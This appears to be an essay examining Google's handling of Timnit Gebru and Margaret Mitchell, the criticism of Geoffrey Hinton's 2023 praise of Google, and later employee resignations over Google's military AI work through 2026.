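Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google well before ChatGPT was released. According to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021), Megan Kacholia, a senior manager, met Gebru in November 2020 and demanded that she retract a paper she had written with Mitchell and other Google researchers. The paper criticized an AI technology that powered some of Google's search results. Gebru was out by early December, and Google fired Mitchell the following February.

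Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. She had set conditions for staying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google treated this as an offer to resign and accepted it at once. Nobody disputes that Google fired Mitchell. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies.

The paper was about large language models. Olson says Gebru and Mitchell raised problems including racial and gender bias, the difficulty of understanding how the models work, and their environmental impact. She simplifies the story when she writes that Google fired both women after they released the paper. Google demanded that the paper be retracted before Gebru left, and it does not accept that it fired her.

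Samy Bengio, a brother of Yoshua Bengio, managed their Ethical AI team, and both women had considered him an ally. Google moved the rest of the team to another executive in February 2021, which reduced his responsibilities, and he resigned in April. His farewell email to staff called the team wonderful and did not mention the dispute, according to Grant and colleagues.

Google's account of Gebru's resignation and Mitchell's conduct may be right. But a manager had first told Gebru, whose job was to study the harms of AI, to withdraw a paper about the harms of AI that Google used. Google may have had honest objections to the paper's quality, but it was also judging criticism of its own technology.

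The dates make this awkward for Hinton. Bard came out after the year in which, he told Metz, Google stopped being a proper steward, and he could blame competition from Microsoft for it. But the dispute with Gebru came in 2020, when, by his account, Google was still behaving well. Google was comfortably ahead then, so no competitor forced it to handle the dispute as it did.

Olson's main objection was that being responsible also means being transparent and accountable, and that Google had a history of stifling internal concerns. Hinton was judging the company by what it released. He had a good case on that narrower question up to the end of 2022, but "Google has acted very responsibly" is a broader claim, and Olson was right to call it only partly true.

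### The complaint about Hinton himself

Some of the anger that week was about Hinton's own record. Mitchell said she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's ouster. In the Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) ran on 3 May, she called it "a privilege" that he could pass over the harms AI was already doing, such as spreading discrimination and hate speech, "to worry about something farther off."

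Meredith Whittaker, a former research manager at Google who by then ran the messaging app Signal, had a similar complaint. She told Olson that she had spent thousands of dollars on lawyers in 2018 after helping organize a walkout of 20,000 Google employees. "It's really, really scary to go up against Google," she said. It bothered her to read glowing portraits of Hinton when people with much less power had taken "real personal risks" to criticize AI and the companies controlling it.

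Olson asked Hinton about his earlier silence, and he declined to respond. She thought he had been worried for some time, and cited a 2015 *New Yorker* article that described him talking at a conference about politicians using AI to terrorize people. When someone asked why he carried on with the research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." This shows he knew AI could be misused, but not that he was withholding the warning he gave in 2023. That warning was mostly about machines taking control, which he had thought was far off until shortly before he resigned.

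In an interview that CNN (2023) broadcast on 2 May, Jake Tapper said that Google had forced Gebru out for voicing concerns and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. Hinton said that their concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He also thought it was easier to voice concerns "if you leave the company first."

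Hinton's answer explains why he had not made the same argument as Gebru, but Tapper had asked whether he should have supported her. Someone can think a colleague is working on a smaller problem and still object when the company tells her to retract a paper about it. Their subjects were also closer than Hinton made them sound. Gebru and her coauthors wrote about what large language models were already doing, and he was worried about what such models might become.

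Hinton's remark about leaving first is true, but at 75, after ten years on a Google salary, he could leave more easily than most of the people Whittaker had in mind. The remark is also in slight tension with his praise for Google, because if employees find it easier to raise concerns about AI from outside, the public learns less from the people who know most. Hinton would say this is true of any employer, but Gebru's case went beyond self-censorship, since a manager had told her to withdraw something she had written.

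Hinton's own experience may have made Google look better to him than it did to others. When he objected to the company's military work in 2018, he complained to one of its founders and was satisfied with the result. A less senior researcher's complaint was unlikely to get the same hearing, and Hinton would have seen mainly how Google handled his own.

### Google since 2023, and what Hinton has said

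After the 2018 protests over that military work, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed the pledge from its website in February 2025, according to a CNN story on iTiger, *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*. In his statement on Hinton's departure, Jeff Dean had cited these principles as evidence of Google's responsible approach.

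In April 2025, nearly two years after their first conversation, Hinton spoke again with Brook Silva-Braga of CBS (2025) and was much more critical of the industry. In remarks quoted by Fortune, he said the big companies were "lobbying to get less AI regulation," although there was hardly any already. He wanted the public to put pressure on governments. In May 2023 he had told Tapper that technology companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control. He may still have believed that they understood the problem best, but he evidently no longer trusted them to act on it unless forced to.

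In a later podcast interview, Hinton accused people at the big technology companies of playing down the risks, but praised Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks* also quotes him on working for such a company: "You can't take their money and then not be influenced." This is a reason to discount what he said as an employee, including his remark in March 2023 that Google would be more careful than Microsoft. It applies less to the correction, which he wrote after resigning, though ten years at Google and his liking for the people there may also have influenced his judgment.

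Hinton's later criticism of Google doesn't show that he wanted to attack the company when he resigned in 2023. The lobbying he complained about was what companies were doing "right now," in April 2025, and Google had dropped its weapons pledge only that February. Criticism of something he already knew about in 2023 would be better evidence, and there is some in the *Guardian* interview, where he said that Google's duty was to its shareholders and not to people in general. He said this within days of denying that he had left to criticize the company. But he began by saying that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect, which a man who had resigned to attack it would hardly have done. That remark fits better with the purpose he gave in the correction.

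Hinton's praise also covered only what Google had done up to then. He told Lazarus that he wanted the public to know how responsible Google had been "so far," and his tweet was also about the company's past conduct. People who cite this praise to defend what Google did later are attributing to Hinton something he never said.

Google's later conduct is open to dispute. In 2026 it agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon, and several employees resigned over the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting the deal from inside and raising it with Dean over lunch before the company signed. Afterwards, he writes, Hassabis insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed." That is hard to reconcile with the removal of the weapons pledge, unless Hassabis meant that they hadn't changed since then. In June a Google director left, saying that management had lost its moral compass.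 *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that the decision to leave had become "unavoidable." Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, also resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left because of the company's current military contracts, not "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse."

Hinton's departure was not, by his own account, a protest of this kind, and he might not now side with the people who resigned. He had long warned against military uses of AI, but in June 2026 he told NBC News that the war in Ukraine had changed his thinking. "I think it's more complicated than I used to think," he said (Çıtak, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict*).
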